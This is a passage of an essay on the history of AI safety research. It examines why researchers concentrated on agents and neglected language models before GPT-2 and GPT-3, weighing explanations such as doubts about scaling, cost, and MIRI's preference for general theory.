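- Theoretical arguments suggested that agents with almost any goal would be dangerous.
- Reinforcement learning seemed to be the way to AGI, and it produces agents.
- Agents are useful, so people would probably build them.

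Another suggested explanation was that powerful predictors lacked a name. The word "agent" prompts people to imagine a more capable agent, but there was no similar word for a model trained to predict everything people write.

The author did not claim to have done better. After reading Karpathy's 2015 article about networks that wrote imitation Shakespeare, the author trained similar networks for fun. Until GPT-3, however, the author never asked what would happen if their predictions kept improving. This is unusually good testimony because the author is admitting a mistake, which was to expect too little from prediction. The author does not recall having thought such models too safe to bother with.

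The essay is less reliable as a history. Its author knew of no explicit pre-GPT discussion of what perfect text prediction would require, but Hutter had based his 2006 compression contest on that question. In a 2011 passage that Branwen quotes, Collobert and colleagues asked whether a machine could learn "the nature of the world" from the small gap between how well people and simple statistical models predict English. People interested in AI safety could easily have missed these discussions.

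In *Pitfalls of the agent model*, Flint (2021) made a broader complaint about modeling systems as agents that receive observations and choose actions by a fixed decision rule. Flint thought this was a sensible way to design a robot vacuum cleaner but a bad habit when applied to everything. Engineers who assume that advanced AI must have a fixed rule will expect to hand over control at a single moment, and will think they must solve every philosophical and technical problem before then. They may also build only systems that fit the assumption.

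This could explain how people overlooked other designs, but it is not specific to language models. A trained GPT-2 also has fixed parameters, and one can describe it as a rule that turns the text so far into the next word. It was unfamiliar because of how people had trained it.

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, gave Filan a still more general explanation in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). He said the strongest criticism of the field "used to be insufficient engagement with machine learning", and that researchers had mostly corrected this. He thought MIRI studied such idealised systems that people could learn little from its results about the first real AGIs. He compared this to designing a train by considering what happens near the speed of light. He also complained that researchers closer to machine learning took optimisation too lightly. If Ngo is right, safety researchers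 neglected language models partly because they neglected all trained networks, including the ones that played games.

### Why a falling loss did not look like intelligence

Branwen's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) gives the best account of why even people who understood the case for prediction doubted it. The case starts with a model that guesses at random, which needs 8 bits to encode each character of text. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5 bits. Learning spelling, common phrases and grammar reduces it further, until at 1 to 2 bits the model writes sentences that sound human for a while. People need about 0.7 bits. To close the remaining gap, the model has to correct its remaining errors, such as mistakes about whether a character is alive or what one dinner guest believes about another.

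But these last improvements look tiny. Branwen's example is the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that gives "he" and "she" equal probability loses one bit there, or about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Learning the letter frequencies saved roughly 200 times as much and took no understanding. A researcher watching the loss fall from 1.20 to 1.19 had little reason to suspect that the model had learned something important.

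Branwen called the argument logically "impeccable" but had never found it convincing. AIXI is also perfectly intelligent in theory, but no computer can run it. Predicting text well enough might have required more text than exists, impossibly large models or a new kind of network. A model might also have kept memorising facts without learning to reason. Branwen had expected the gains to be levelling off by about 100 billion parameters, and knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively what GPT-3 would be able to do.

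Some people still doubted the value of scale after GPT-3. The LessWrong post *larger language models may disappoint you* accepted that GPT-3 was meaningfully smarter than GPT-2 but doubted that another affordable increase in size would bring a similar improvement. Acceptance took longer outside the safety field. Samuel Albanie, quoted in *The compute theory of everything* (2026), wrote in December 2025 that many senior engineers had only that year been shocked into taking scale seriously. Safety researchers who changed their minds in 2020 or 2021 were early by comparison.

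### OpenAI's safety staff

The people who turned to language models first say they did so for safety reasons. Amodei told a16z's *Improving AI* that GPT-2 convinced him that scaling would continue to work. In a later conversation among Anthropic's founders, he said the whole reason for making the models larger was that the existing ones were not smart enough for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI tried on GPT-2. Chris Olah, another founder, added that the scaling work was done within OpenAI's safety team, partly because they thought forecasting AI's progress would help people take safety seriously, and Amodei agreed.

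These founders run a company that sells language models, so they have an interest in presenting their earlier work as safety research. But OpenAI's 2019 study of GPT-2 supports part of their account. Its researchers already thought language models were probably too weak for the safety methods they wanted to use.

### Did a belief in harmlessness cause the neglect?

The opinions on record do not fit the explanation that safety researchers neglected predictors because they thought them harmless. If that were the reason, we would expect researchers to have studied predictors if they thought them dangerous and left them alone if they thought them safe.

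| Person | View of predictors | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | In mid-2019, thought that people could make them safe | Wrote about them, until he stopped expecting prediction alone to produce AGI |
| Amodei | In 2013, thought a question-answering AI without broader goals was plausible | Co-led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 study |
| Yudkowsky | Thought an oracle without goals would be safe, but expected AI to have goals long before anyone could build one | Worked on the theory of agents |
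| Armstrong | Thought them dangerous even if they wanted only to be accurate | Designed safer oracles and tested them in small simulations |
| Christiano | Thought an ideal predictor probably dangerous, but was much less sure about real ones | Co-wrote the 2019 study and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team |

Byrnes is the clearest counterexample. He took up predictors *because* he thought they might be a safe route to AGI. Amodei's case is similar but weaker, because he may have changed his mind in the six years between the 2013 conversation and GPT-2.

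Yudkowsky's stated reason for not working on a kind of oracle he called safe was the extra 50 years it would take to build, so he fits the theory less well than he seems to. He would have had no more reason to study it if he had thought it dangerous and just as distant. He also expected any oracle that people were likely to build sooner to have goals, and he said so to persuade people that it was not safe.

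Armstrong's case shows that someone could believe in the danger and still not turn to language models. He studied predictors for years, but in the abstract, and the problem that concerned him did not obviously arise for a model trained on existing text.

Christiano's research on supervising advanced AI gave him practical reasons to work with language. Ngo told Filan that a main insight behind this research was that imitating people could be very powerful without being equally dangerous. If Ngo is right, Christiano was drawn to imitation because it was relatively safe. By the time of his own interview with Filan (2021), Christiano had led OpenAI's language model alignment team.

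This comparison has a serious weakness because it includes only people who left a record of what they thought about predictors. Someone who decided in 2016 that language models were harmless, and never thought about them again, probably wrote nothing about them. The five cases show that believing predictors were harmless did not generally lead these people to neglect them, but they cannot rule out an effect on other people.

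### The rival explanations

The weakness of language models before 2019 explains well why safety researchers ran few experiments on them, but not why they wrote so little theory about them. Researchers had spent years writing about AIXI, Solomonoff's predictor and superintelligent oracles, none of which anyone could build. They could have written just as easily about a perfect predictor of text. To explain why few did, one has to add that they did not expect the language models of the time to become anything like it.

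That makes doubts about scale the more important explanation, at least for people who worked with neural networks. Differences between laboratories support it. In 2020 Branwen wrote that DeepMind wanted to find the right algorithms by reproducing the mammalian brain piece by piece, and that Google Brain was too interested in practical results to make expensive bets. OpenAI, which had less money, was betting that simple networks would become much more capable if they were large enough. OpenAI built GPT-3, and its safety staff were among the first to experiment on GPT-2. However, Branwen was judging these companies from outside, and OpenAI's safety staff also had the advantage of working alongside the people who built the model.

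Branwen also remembered how weak neural networks had seemed in 2008, when even their promoters could demonstrate little beyond recognising handwritten digits. He credited Shane Legg with expecting them to succeed roughly when they did. But Legg expected much of the progress to come from neuroscience, and the company he co-founded became famous for reinforcement learning.

Game-playing programs were more exciting than text predictors in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players. That excitement may have influenced people who entered the field around then, but it cannot explain why Omohundro and Yudkowsky were already concentrating on agents in 2008. People who worked on games could also still notice language models. John Schulman, who co-led OpenAI's reinforcement learning group and worked on games such as *Dota*, discussed on the podcast Manifold whether GPT-2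 showed that a network could learn common sense from text.

Cost is a weaker explanation for the late turn to language models than it first appears. GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days to train, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a million billion operations per second. OpenAI estimated that DeepMind had already used about 1,860, roughly half as much, on AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself Go. Branwen put the cost of GPT-3 at around $5 million, which a large company could easily afford if it believed in the result. A university group or a small charity could not, so cost may explain why outsiders did not train such models themselves. But they could download a small version of GPT-2 for free from February 2019.

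MIRI's case differed again because its researchers were looking for general tools rather than the most promising existing system. *MIRI's Approach* argued that people need such tools to analyse smarter-than-human search processes before using those processes. It compared the tools to probability theory, which neural network researchers could have done without for quite a while but needed in order to understand modern algorithms. In the month GPT-2 appeared, Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant published *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing any agent that is part of the world it acts on, such as having to fit its model of the world inside that world. Demski was also interested in predictors, and wrote his parable about a prediction machine later that year.

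The 2013 conversation suggests that MIRI ignored the machine learning of its day partly by choice, a further reason that participants seldom mention now. Muehlhauser said that the fastest route to AGI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", but MIRI did not plan to study such systems because it wanted to design a safe one from the beginning. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of approaching some AGI project decades later and handing it results that would make its AI safe. MIRI would have had much the same reason to ignore GPT-2.

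No single explanation fits everyone. The wish for general theory explains MIRI's choices best, and doubts about scale explain those of people closer to machine learning. Better evidence could separate the causes:

| Explanation | Evidence that would favour it over the others |
|---|---|
| Predictors seemed harmless | Old emails or research plans that reject work on language models because they posed no danger |
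| Language models were weak | People who already believed in scale also waited for GPT-2 before planning any work on language |
| Few expected scale to be enough | Plans from 2016 to 2019 that consider language models and reject them as a dead end |
| Games attracted the attention | Researchers who joined before AlphaGo were less interested in reinforcement learning than those who joined after it |
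| Models were costly or closed | Work by outsiders rose sharply once OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November 2019 |
| Theorists wanted general results | The same people ignored working game-players as much as language models, and kept to theory after GPT-3 |

Research plans and funding applications from those years would be the most useful evidence, because people wrote them before they knew what would happen, but few are public.

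### Was the focus on agents reasonable?

The case for the early focus on agents begins with the evidence available in 2016, when the laboratories most openly interested in AGI were training agents and text predictors wrote nonsense. The theoretical arguments about agents did not depend on the technology of the time, and critics who now find them too abstract mostly accept that the danger they described is real. Developers later turned language models into agents, so the work on agents was not wasted. Even "Simulators", whose author spent most of their time thinking about GPT, uses older concepts such as goal-directedness and the difference between a system's own objective and the one it was trained on.

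Earlier attention to language models might also have done harm. OpenAI's safety team helped make GPT models larger, and critics have accused Anthropic's founders of speeding up the development of dangerous AI in this way. If more safety researchers had believed in 2017 that larger models would be much more capable, some of them might have helped to build them.

The case against the focus assumes only that people could have thought prediction might become important, not that they could have foreseen GPT-3. Christiano had made a similar argument about known methods in general in 2016. Under a modest rule that divides research in proportion to probability, a 10 percent chance that predictors would become central would have justified about nine of the 92 technical safety papers listed for 2019. One reason to put the chance that high was that LeCun, one of the best-known researchers in machine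 learning, had been making the case for prediction since 2016.

The argument that the late turn was reasonable is strongest for the lack of experiments before 2019, when there was little worth experimenting on, and weakest for the months after GPT-2. By August 2019 Byrnes had publicly asked for an experiment on manipulative predictions, and anyone with a small GPT-2 model and a few weeks could have tried one, whatever they believed about scale.
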